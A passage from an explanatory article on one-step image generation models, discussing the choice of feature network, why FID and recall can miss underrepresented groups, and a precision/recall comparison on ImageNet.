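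Pretrained networks are not always necessary. On gene activity data from 16,839 cells, principal component analysis gave the most stable matching and the best average results, because the directions in which cells vary most are those that separate cell types. Deng and colleagues also trained robot controllers without a feature network, and on most tasks these one-step models were as successful as a 100-step diffusion model.

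### What the scores can miss

The table also shows that FID is only loosely tied to coverage. The 50% masked autoencoder has the best FID, 3.46, but a recall of only 0.44. DINOv3 features have a slightly worse FID and a recall of 0.64. Inception features give a better FID than the 75% masked autoencoder but less than half its coverage. FID is computed from Inception features, so a generator trained on them is optimised on the same features used to score it. Van Assel and colleagues found the pictures from that generator visibly worse.

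The leading FID results have a milder version of this problem. Deng and colleagues' best feature network had some extra training on ImageNet labels, which Inception also learned from. Without that training, the FID was 1.72 instead of 1.54, so most of the result doesn't depend on it. W-Flow uses the same released feature networks, so its gain over the kernel model doesn't come from more favourable features.

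Even with neutral features, FID would be a poor test for a lost minority, because it compares only the means and covariances of the features. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data and its average features lie a distance Δ from the average of the rest. Losing the whole group moves the overall mean by 0.05Δ, which adds 0.0025Δ² to the FID. The change in covariance adds less than this unless the group lies more than about two standard deviations away. A modest improvement in the other 95% could hide the loss.

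Deng and colleagues did measure recall on ImageNet, in the way that earlier work had done for other models.

| Model | Passes per picture | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, a GAN | 1 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model | 500 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2, a flow model | 500 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Kernel force, compressed codes, large | 1 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Kernel force, pixels, large | 1 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

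Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the region covered by real ones, the reverse of recall. On these numbers, the kernel models cover ImageNet about as well as models that take hundreds of steps, which is the best direct evidence that the collapse in the small tests can be avoided at scale. The comparison is slightly unfair to the multi-step models because they use guidance, which tends to trade variety for quality, while the large kernel model on compressed codes had its best FID with guidance at its lowest setting.

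Recall can also miss underrepresented groups, because it counts a real picture as covered if any generated picture is close enough. A group that the model generates a tenth as often as it should can still count in full. This matters less for whole classes on ImageNet, because the generator takes the class as an input and the program computes the forces for each class separately, with 64 generated pictures and at most 128 real ones. Within a class, unusual breeds, poses and backgrounds still have to compete with typical ones for samples, as the children did with the old people.
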